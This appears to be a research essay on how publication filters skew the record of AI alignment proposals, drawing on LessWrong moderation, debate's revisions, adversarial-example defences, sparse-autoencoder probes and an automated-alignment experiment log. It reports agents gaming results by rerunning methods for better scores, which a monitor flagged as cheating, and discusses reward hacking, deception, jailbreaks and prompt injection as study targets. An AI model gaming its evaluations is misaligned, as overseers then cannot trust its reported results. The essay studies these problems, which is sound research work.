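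The moderators' counts are rough. In July 2025, the moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were describing an emergent, "recursive" process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed an average nearer 8 a day, up from less than 1. Raemon found this slightly confusing, because the moderators were processing about 30 new users each morning and probably rejecting more than three-quarters of them for machine-written text. At that rate they would reject nearly 700 new users a month, though posts also bunch up when moderators put off the task.

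Most of these newcomers weren't proposing alignment methods. A page of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from mid-2025 shows ten rejected posts, including a new economic system, a theory of consciousness and quantum physics, and a model of three-dimensional time. The moderators rejected seven for relying on a language model, one because they couldn't be sure that a person had written it, and two because they were difficult to evaluate. One of those two, a "new paradigm" for evaluating AI reasoning, comes closest to an alignment proposal. The moderators didn't cite a counterexample to any of the ten. The same page also shows a rejected comment from somebody who had taught a course on AI safety at Princeton and was offering the reading list, so the moderators don't turn away only beginners.

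By early 2026 Raemon was seeing fewer reports of awakened chatbots and more of machine-learning experiments that newcomers had run with a chatbot's help. The experiment reports sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. In a couple of cases the moderators disagreed about whether the work was legitimate.

LessWrong changed its rules on AI-written text in 2026 (*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*). Until then, authors who wrote with AI were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the usual chatbot style. In practice this banned AI-written text, and the moderators enforced the ban far more consistently against newcomers than against established users. Authors may now include such text in labelled blocks. The moderators also lowered the score above which a detector automatically rejects posts,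 and the detector now checks established users too. A newcomer's post that is mostly labelled AI text will probably still be rejected. But the rule doesn't cover research, so newcomers may develop an argument with a chatbot and then write it up themselves.

Established users still have an easier time. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that he would have to label several widely read posts he had written with substantial AI help. Moderators found that the detector scored them at zero and told him they were fine. When he suggested that authors could vouch for their text, a moderator answered that newcomers do so every day in posts that are largely machine-written.

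The EA Forum (2026), a related site for people interested in effective altruism, took a milder approach in July and began testing automatic labels based on a detector's score. That leaves more proposals in view, which somewhat hurts the good ones. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed* argues that unmarked machine-written posts take up readers' time and make them less likely to notice a newcomer's good idea.

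### Refusal in place of rebuttal

Public rebuttals of beginners' proposals, like the one an ELK entrant invited from ARC in 2022, may once have increased the count of broken proposals. Someone who submits a rough idea to LessWrong now is more likely to get a standard message, and the idea then appears in the rejection log, where it counts as neither broken nor surviving. The evidence for this change is the moderators' own account and a small sample of their decisions, so it doesn't show how many naive proposals still get through and are rebutted.

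Stricter moderation raises the average quality of the proposals readers see, but it can also hide a large share of the sound ones. Suppose newcomers submit 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. If moderators reject 95% of the unsound proposals and half of the sound ones, about 50 unsound and 5 sound proposals get through. The share of sound proposals rises from 1% to about 9%.

Nobody knows the real error rates, and machine-written prose makes them harder to judge. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* says that a paper written with a chatbot reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless. Experienced readers have seen dozens of worthless ones, so they stop reading at the first signs of chatbot style. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it filters by author as well as by idea. People who write in a second language have an obvious reason to use a chatbot, and the essay advises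 them that broken English now puts readers off less than chatbot prose does.

In *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer to LessWrong wonders how many other users "were rejected in a similar manner". Readers can look for an answer in the site's log of rejected submissions, but few other places that receive alignment proposals publish the ones they reject.

Some people never submit anything because they expect harsh criticism. In the comments on Christiano's 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, one reader told Yudkowsky that when someone so respected writes at length that other people's attempts are useless, they stop proposing plans, even if they think they have a solution. Another had questions and criticisms that they had decided never to post. Yudkowsky replied that people who think they have solutions should talk, and he suspected they also feared disapproval from other people. A third reader suggested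 a separate place where people could post ideas they expect to be dumb.

The reader who had kept his list of disagreements private was a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment. When Yudkowsky asked why, the student ranked his reasons. The main one was the effort of turning the list into a proper post, followed by his fear that people would take him for a self-impressed beginner, and then his expectation that someone better known would write a better reply. He was criticizing an essay, but the same reasons would apply to proposing a new method. They would deter cautious people more than overconfident ones, and chatbots encourage the overconfident. The newcomers who do post may therefore have worse ideas than those who don't.

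### What AI companies leave unpublished

Researchers at AI companies can easily find an audience, but their employers may not let them publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 about interpretability. Only one was about model organisms, and none was about controlling AI systems that might be misaligned.

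The count leaves out unpublished research, which the report calls a potentially significant limitation. A company may keep a result to itself because competitors could use it, because it would help attackers, or because writing a paper takes too much time. These reasons apply more to some topics than to others. Details of some defences against misuse are risky to publish, for example, while interpretability results are mostly harmless. An empty category could therefore mean that companies did no work on the topic or that they did not publish it.

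*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) collects differing accounts from current and former OpenAI staff of how much safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of it goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing mostly practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. But Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that his own freedom to publish might not be typical.

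A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. If managers apply the same preference to technical work, a researcher who breaks one of the company's methods will have to wait to publish until somebody repairs it, and outsiders will see the repaired method first.

Two Anthropic researchers gave more favourable accounts. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These accounts are few, several are anonymous, and one person gathered them.

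*On closed-door AI safety research* attributes most unpublished safety work to ordinary causes, especially lack of time and results too small for a paper. It also suggests that a company might hide a method that works because the method makes its products more reliable than a competitor's. A company might also hide a working method that costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. These motives would keep successes out of the public record, unlike fear of bad publicity, which would mostly keep out failures.

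A commenter on the essay expects companies to withhold research on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge) because it also makes models more capable. The published papers don't fit this prediction very well. Delaney and colleagues put such research under human feedback, their largest category, so companies have evidently published a fair amount of it, though they may still be withholding a great deal.

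The most detailed report of formal restrictions is about Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had begun vetting papers more strictly, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers also said the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

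The newspaper was writing about AI research in general, so its report is only indirect evidence about alignment proposals. A six-month wait would leave the public record out of date but would not permanently keep anything out of it. Withholding unflattering results is more serious, because publication then depends on what the researchers found.

### MIRI's non-disclosure policy

MIRI publicly adopted a much broader restriction. In his 2018 research update, Soares wrote that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. MIRI worried that its findings might help others build more powerful AI. It also wanted its researchers to feel free to follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to share.

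Exceptions to a nondisclosure rule can bias the record. Under MIRI's rule, a working method was more likely to be released than a dead end, because the benefits of publishing a working method are easier to name. Even so, outsiders mainly learned that the project had largely failed, because MIRI had to explain a change of strategy to its supporters.

### Seven years of debate

AI safety via debate shows the kind of refinement that often happens in private, because its authors published the early versions and the faults they found in them.

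Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge decides who has won. This is meant to let people supervise AI systems on questions that people could not answer alone. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

The debate proposal came with a mathematical argument and a small experiment. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle questions whose answers have a short, checkable proof (the class NP). If two debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. In the experiment, an automated judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six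 of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

Beth Barnes and Christiano then tested debate with human debaters. They reported in early 2020 that a dishonest debater could avoid defeat by using a vague term and changing its meaning later. To address this, they proposed cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the argument that does not yet know which meaning will be convenient.

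"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (December 2020) described a problem with debate as an alignment method. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but has no step to attack. She can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could not tell the two situations apart.

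In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a reply called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99% without finding the hidden mistake. If the steps are treated as independent, the whole argument has a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover gains nothing by challenging any of these estimates, because it can't locate the mistake either and the estimates are right on average.

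The same doubt could discredit a sound argument that needs every one of its 100 steps. The paper therefore assumes that honest provers can find stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the steps shift slightly, and proves that an honest debater can then win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. It is not yet known whether the questions that matter most for safety have stable arguments.

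Using the illustrative break rates from earlier and assuming no filter, someone who counts debate as one broken proposal gets odds of 2 to 1 for "hard". Someone who counts the original, the version with cross-examination and the 2025 version as three independent attempts, two broken and one unbroken, gets 4 to 3 for "hard". If the same people had worked in private and announced only the 2025 version, an outsider would get 3 to 1 for "easy".

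Debate is best counted as one improving line of work. The versions share a central idea and several authors, and each later version fixed a fault in an earlier one, so they are far from independent. By 2025 this work had produced a partial success, a method with a proof that holds under a condition nobody has shown to be met in practice. A reader who looked it up in 2021 would have correctly concluded that the version available then was broken.

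## Which successes and failures get written up

Most people who test a method, unlike the researchers who developed debate, have little reason to write up its faults, and whether they do often depends on what they found. Nobody has measured this selection effect for alignment proposals. The nearest comparison is research on image classifiers, where critics have been breaking published methods for years and have recorded how they chose their targets.

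### Broken defences for image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. A defence is a classifier built to label such images correctly. Researchers judge these defences much as they judge alignment proposals, by the worst case, so one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of security.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted by that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. They looked for defences presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, so they left out one meant only for less informed attackers. They also left out two with mathematical proofs, and included a method for detecting altered images that had not been proposed as a defence.

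The attacks defeated six of the nine defenses completely and a seventh partly. The other two used adversarial training, which trains a classifier to label altered images correctly. One still got 47% of altered images right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The other got only 15% right, even though the alterations were half as large, but its authors had not claimed much more.

Athalye and colleagues chose the nine defences by what they claimed, not by whether they broke, so 7 out of 9 (78%) is a fairer estimate of the break rate than one based on a critic's favourite targets. But their rule excluded three other defences, and if all three had held, the rate would be 7 out of 12, or 58%. The seven that broke also shared a weakness that made them look strong in ordinary tests, so they amount to fewer than seven independent failures.

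Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined. Each had passed peer review at one of three leading conferences. The team chose only one defence per idea and dropped none after seeing the results. If 79% of all defences were breakable, thirteen chosen at random would all break only about one time in twenty. But these weren't chosen at random, and taking one defence per idea gives little weight to adversarial training, which has dozens of variants.

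Tramèr and colleagues noticed that earlier attack papers usually described only the attack that worked. A failed attack is some evidence that a defence is sound. If critics publish only their successes, a defence that survived five serious attempts looks the same as one that nobody tried to break.

Most defences never get this much attention. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched almost all the papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and found 1,652 that might describe defences. They narrowed these to 211 that were distinct and had public code, but could run only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed were ineffective. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number above 50,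 which is about 3% of 1,652.

The number is low partly because researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution. Carlini and colleagues explain that published attacks tend to reveal a new kind of failure in many defences at once. Critics therefore prefer vivid breaks, as people who distrust the record suspect, but this preference also keeps dull breaks out of the record. A defence with a familiar flaw may have no published break because nobody would get credit for pointing the flaw out. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes an official conference track for such work. It relies partly on anecdotes because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about published critiques.

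Looking only at RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, gives a very different impression from reading only the attack papers. Of its 98 CIFAR-10 defences, 93 get at least 29% of images right under attack, and the other five get less than 10%. An ordinary classifier gets 0%. The version of adversarial training that survived in 2018 gets 44%, and the top entry in April 2026, from a 2024 paper, gets 73.7%. Leaderboards of this kind exclude defences that are hard to test reliably, including many that attack papers later break, and they list many variants of adversarial training separately.

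The leaderboard does not show how much less accurate these robust classifiers are than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Papers on defences rarely make this comparison, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made it for 186 robust classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 list, they were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and about 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. On a harder set with 100 categories, the gap with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design was 17.5 points. Even the successful defences therefore look better in their own papers than they would beside an ordinary classifier.

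*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls even this simple form of the problem largely unsolved after a decade. That is fair if solving it means that small alterations no longer cause errors, since the best defence still fails on about a quarter of the images. But adversarial training is a clear partial success if the standard is doing better than an undefended classifier.

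The record may contain fewer breaks for language models even if their defences are no better. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicts that outsiders will test these defences less often, because the models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. Rando and colleagues add that companies change their models without announcement, so outsiders may not know which version they tested. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but say that most can still produce harmful answers under attack.

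### A negative result from Google DeepMind

Researchers sometimes report that their own methods have failed. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognisable concept, which might let developers see whether a model was only pretending to share their goals.

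The team had no list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so it tested whether the features were useful for detecting requests with harmful intent, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. The team trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A detector that relied on a few meaningful features should do well on unfamiliar examples, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

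Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse than the simplest alternative, a linear probe, which is a basic classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little chat data, but training them further on chats closed only about half the gap.

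The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the team then removed. Smith and colleagues point out that removing them slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned those differences and done worse later. They also thought they could have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

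The team gave research on improving the tool a lower priority, without abandoning the tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. By December the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting each task with the simplest methods and designing new ones only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become a big convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

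Other researchers disputed what the experiment had shown. Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten a linear probe at this task. He thought the result was stronger evidence against the usefulness of interpretability in general than against sparse autoencoders. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known technical faults, not this experiment alone. Someone tallying failures would record one broken method, even though the people closest to the work disagree about which method failed.

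### Whether a less secure team would have published

Smith and colleagues did not think their results were a good fit for a paper, so they posted them on a forum, which did not require a journal's approval. They worked for a large company, had other projects to move to, and knew that other groups had found similar problems. They also had a change of direction to explain, as MIRI did in 2020. A doctoral student whose thesis depended on sparse autoencoders would have had few of these advantages, and a start-up selling a product based on them would have had a strong reason not to disclose the results.

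Security isn't essential for publishing a negative result, though. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports one even though its researchers "really wanted SAEs to win". Their promising results kept disappearing when they compared SAEs with a strong alternative. Forum readers also credited DeepMind's team for its candour, and LessWrong promoted the post partly because it reported negative results and a change of mind.

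People who kept such results to themselves are harder to find, but one wrote about it in the comments. In 2023, this commenter's group found that linear probes classified well, though mostly by fitting accidental patterns, and that an even simpler method worked very well. The group published these findings only as one figure in a longer paper on another subject. The commenter now thought that they should perhaps have been a separate paper. A separate paper might have led later researchers to compare sparse autoencoders with these simple methods sooner.

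Weak comparisons are common elsewhere in machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. They found claims of beating traditional methods in 93% of the articles, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. A researcher who stops at the first encouraging comparison has a success to publish, even though testing against a stronger method might have produced a null result.

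Researchers may find it easier to report failures once a few other groups have done so. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a leading conference in 2026, mentions a growing number of negative results. In an artificial test with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The early record of a technique may therefore be much too favourable even if the later record isn't.

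### How often researchers share null results

At the end of 2024, the publisher Springer Nature surveyed more than 11,000 researchers in all major disciplines (*What 11,000 researchers said about null results*). The survey gives some idea of what happens when an experiment shows no effect, though it did not measure alignment research. Of the respondents, 85% thought it was important to share such results. Among those who had obtained any, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

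Respondents who had submitted null results reported that journals accepted 58% of their most recent such manuscripts. Yet 69% of those who valued sharing null results but had never tried it expected journals to reject them. Fewer of this group worried about how their peers would see them (21%) or about their careers (13%). Worries about reputation or career may therefore suppress fewer null results than the expectation of rejection does.

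Those fears have some basis. One American physicist who responded to the survey described publishing a paper showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. The paper is now well cited, but the physicist lost a grant because of it. However, among respondents who had published null results in a journal, 72% reported some benefit and 20% reported some harm. People who expected serious harm may have decided against publishing, so the 20% figure probably understates the risk.

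The survey counted researchers rather than results, so it can't show how many null results are missing. A researcher who had ten null results and submitted one counts as having submitted. People who care about null results were also more likely to answer. Both problems make sharing look more common than it is. But alignment researchers often publish on forums, which takes less effort than publishing in a journal, so they may share more of their failures than the 30% figure suggests.

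### RLHF and the standard for "broken"

AI companies widely use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Many people who worry about superhuman AI still count it as a failed proposal, because raters can't reliably reward good behaviour once they no longer understand what the system is doing. People can therefore agree on every fact about current chatbots and still disagree about whether RLHF has failed.

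| Standard | Does RLHF meet it? |
|---|---|
| It improves current models | Yes, and even its critics expect it to fix some problems |
| It prevents harmful answers under deliberate attack | No, since most models still give some |
| It leaves the remaining faults visible | No, according to Wentworth |
| It works on systems that understand more than their raters | Unknown in practice, but it fails ARC's worst-case test |

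Wentworth deliberately sets a demanding standard in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He reasons that people will probably survive if they can find and fix faults by trial and error, so he thinks they should judge methods mainly by how well they would work if trial and error failed. By that standard he considers RLHF uniquely terrible, because it is the only proposal he knows of that makes faults harder to see. He would not accept "partial success" as a compromise, because a method that fixes nine visible faults and hides a tenth could leave people worse off.

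He also considers the objection that companies and governments reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century human abilities. His verdict therefore depends on how dangerous future systems will be, which the performance of current chatbots can't settle.

The choice of standard can greatly affect a tally. With the illustrative break rates used earlier and no filter, one survivor favours "easy" by 3 to 1 and one break favours "hard" by 2 to 1, so counting RLHF as a break instead of a survivor changes the odds by a factor of 6. But someone who adopts the stricter standard should also change the break rates. Most current methods would probably fail on systems much smarter than their overseers even if alignment were fairly easy, because researchers developed them for weaker systems. With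 the higher break rates from the earlier example, 95% if alignment is hard and 90% if it is easy, RLHF's failure favours "hard" by only about 1.06 to 1.

There is also some evidence that work of this kind is under-reported. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on "iterative alignment", the broad category of training methods that includes RLHF. It lists 18 publications from that work, the same number as for unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model), which only 10 to 50 people work on.

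Those counts are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each topic, listed only some of the output, and admit that they mostly captured work that is easy to write a paper about. Much of the 500 people's work is routine product work that would never have become a paper. Still, if a small change to training makes a chatbot slightly more honest, the company benefits whether or not anyone writes up the result.

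### Which way the record leans

The three cases distort the record in different directions. Among image classifiers, critics who chose defences without regard to the outcome still broke most of them, so a preference for vivid breaks did not create the field's poor reputation. The larger distortion was in the defence papers, whose claims looked sound until somebody tested them. The sparse autoencoder results corrected a similar bias, which persists when null results go unpublished. In both fields, a reader who relied on the papers proposing new methods would have been too optimistic.

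RLHF makes the record look too pessimistic only to readers who count a useful method as a plain failure. It is weaker evidence of a publication filter than the other two cases, because RLHF is already well known. Many smaller improvements may have gone unpublished, and the staffing figures suggest that they have. But finding them would not settle how to classify RLHF, since people would still disagree about whether working on today's models is enough for a method to count as a success.

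## What an unbiased sample of attempts would look like

To learn how often alignment proposals fail, a researcher has to start from a list of attempts and find out what became of each one. Reading more papers will not reveal the failure rate, because every paper has already passed the filters. The sample is unbiased only if the study meets five requirements.

- The list, or sampling frame, is complete before anyone knows how the attempts turned out. ARC's 2022 contest came close, but entrants had already thrown away the ideas they didn't like.
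- A fixed rule determines what counts as one attempt. Without such a rule, debate can enter the tally once or three times.
- The researchers define "broken" before they examine anything. RLHF passes by some standards and fails by others, so anyone who chooses the standard afterwards can also choose the verdict.
- Every attempt gets the same scrutiny. Otherwise a neglected idea and one that survived a serious attack both count as unbroken.
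- Somebody follows the revised versions. A study that stopped at the first verdict would count the early draft of a method that later worked as a failure.

An incomplete sampling frame is the hardest fault to repair, because researchers can re-examine an old proposal by a new standard but can't examine one they have never heard of. If the list of attempts is complete and each has the same chance of selection, a break regains its full weight as evidence. Researchers don't have to examine the whole list, since a random sample adds only sampling error.

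### Trial registries and registered reports

Medicine has lists of this kind in the trial records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The antidepressant figures that Nissen and colleagues used come from *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues. Turner's team took the FDA's reviews of 12 drugs, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article to match each trial.

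The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that 22 of the 36 trials the FDA judged negative or questionable never appeared, and that 11 of the 14 that appeared gave the impression that the drug had worked. Someone who read only the journals would have seen success in 94% of the trials, compared with 51% in the FDA's files, and drug effects 32% larger than those in the files.

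Those 11 trials show why a sampling frame needs more than titles. A researcher who checked only whether each trial had led to an article would have counted these 11 as honestly reported. Turner's team could catch them because the FDA's files included the result on each trial's main measure.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise under the same title for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. Accurate reporting of negative results had risen to 47%, from 11% on a slightly different count of the older trials, possibly because US rules on registering trials and reporting their results had become stricter. The improvement was uneven, though. For one drug, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

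The losses add up across stages. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* combined 105 older and newer trials. Of the 52 that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 27 had no published article, 10 were reported as positive, and 5 more had an abstract concluding that the treatment worked. A hurried reader would recognise only the remaining 10 as failures.

Social scientists have no such regulator, but *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used a substitute. A US programme runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review, and it keeps a list of every experiment it has run. The study followed 221 of these experiments, whatever their results. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Researchers never wrote up about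 two-thirds of the null results, so most of the loss happened before any editor saw a manuscript.

Registered reports prevent some of this selection. Before the researchers collect any data, the journal reviews their plan and agrees to publish the outcome. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Bias probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may prefer this format for hypotheses they doubt.

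The public record in fields such as psychiatry has favoured successes, whereas the record in theoretical alignment may favour failures. A complete list of attempts would reveal either bias. Alignment researchers would probably find it harder to agree on what to measure than to compile such a list. Psychiatrists can compare a drug with a placebo on a standard symptom scale, but alignment researchers have nothing similar for most proposals.

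### Anthropic's log of automated attempts

Researchers do have such measures for some faults of current models, and Chen and colleagues have produced a nearly full record of attempts to fix ten alignment failures. Five AI agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. Every method got the same amount of training, about half an hour on one graphics processor.

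Before each training run, an agent wrote down why it expected the method to work, at least five earlier works, the training objective and the data source. The system froze this text and another AI checked it against the code, so the agent couldn't decide afterwards that it had been testing something else. The log contains 1,601 of these descriptions.

This meets several of the requirements. The list existed before the outcomes, the standard was fixed, and every trained method for a given failure was put through the same tests. The log also included revised versions, since the agents spent most of their time improving earlier methods.

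Chen and colleagues plot the methods that failed the ability check, but they don't give an overall failure rate for the ten main runs. They do give counts for two larger experiments, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a single model. One experiment used GLM-4-32B and the other Qwen2.5-72B, both openly available language models. A set of checks rejected any version that had, for example, started refusing harmless requests or become significantly worse on one of the ten behaviours. With these counts, a broken attempt can be defined in two ways.

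| Definition of "broken" | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by at least one check | 73 of 340 (21%) | 90 of 227 (40%) |
| Did not improve all ten behaviours | 224 of 340 (66%) | 86 of 227 (38%) |

Attempts on the larger model failed about twice as often as those on the smaller one by the first definition, and much less often by the second. Neither definition is unreasonable, so someone who had seen the results could pick whichever one suited their argument.

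The checks also changed which method won. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 out of a perfect 100, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed got under 22, and every attempt that scored between the two failed the same check. A researcher who set the refusal rule after seeing these scores would have had a strong reason to relax it.

The ability check in the ten main runs was more lenient than it looked. A method usually passed unless a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made their models somewhat worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but they passed because the drops were within the margin of error. With a larger test and a stricter limit, some of the winners might have counted as broken.

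Some attempts were never tested. In a further experiment on jailbreaks, the agents proposed 1,188 methods but trained and scored only 453, of which 405 passed the checks. Only 11% of the scored methods failed, but 62% of the proposals had no outcome. A study that leaves out such proposals has to explain why they went untested, because an agent or a person may drop an idea after seeing early signs that it will fail.

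### How many attempts the log really contains

The log is weakest on the rule for what counts as one attempt, because many of the methods were similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known paper from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents had read the same literature and could see one another's results.

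Chen and colleagues measured variety by sorting methods into families and calculating the entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of methods in family i, and 2ᴴ is the number of equally common families that would give the same entropy. In a jailbreak experiment with eight families, H fell to about 0.4 in the second half of the runs, so 2ᴴ was about 1.3. By then the agents were making many variations on little more than one approach.

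Some teams started with five different proposals from human researchers, one for each agent. Their entropy was 1.9 at first (equivalent to 3.7 families), compared with 1.5 (2.8 families) for teams whose agents all started from the same human idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

Even the count of methods depends on the definition. The numbers printed beside the plots of the ten main runs add up to 1,660, not 1,601. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but anyone using the log as a sampling frame would have to resolve it first.

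### What a paper on the winners would have left out

If Chen and colleagues had published only the best method for each failure, readers would have seen ten attempts, all successful, each closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. They could not have told how many methods had been tried, how many had damaged the model, or how much of each winning score was luck.

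The bias from luck grows with the number of attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would appear almost 8 points better than it was. The actual bias is smaller because some methods are better than others.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score. One of these reruns ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. Human researchers who repeat a noisy experiment until it works may not think of it as cheating, and usually nobody is monitoring them.

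For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ran an automated audit on four methods from different points in the ranking. In the audit, one AI invents new situations and another rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so the winner was no safer than the mid-ranked one, although its benchmark score was far higher. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

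The deception method that did worst in the audit had improved slightly on every benchmark the experiment used, yet its audit score of 8.1 was significantly worse than that of no training at all. Nobody would have written a paper about this method, but readers need its result to judge how much a small benchmark gain means.

The winning methods also depend on what the agents try to improve. When one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two held-out benchmarks, the changes were −12% and +2%, but the method closed 69% of the gap on a third, so its gains were not limited to one test. Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods did about as well as the untrained model when averaged over the held-out benchmarks. If each of these three teams had published only the result on its own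 benchmark, the record would contain three successes.

The 30 ideas from human researchers are a small but unusually clean sample. People had up to eight hours to develop an idea. A second expert then checked that it followed the rules and was technically sound, and Chen and colleagues implemented every accepted idea and trained it three times. The researchers couldn't withdraw an idea after seeing the result. People submitted ten ideas for social bias, power seeking and reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. These were the three alignment failures on which every human idea broke, so at least a third of the sample broke.

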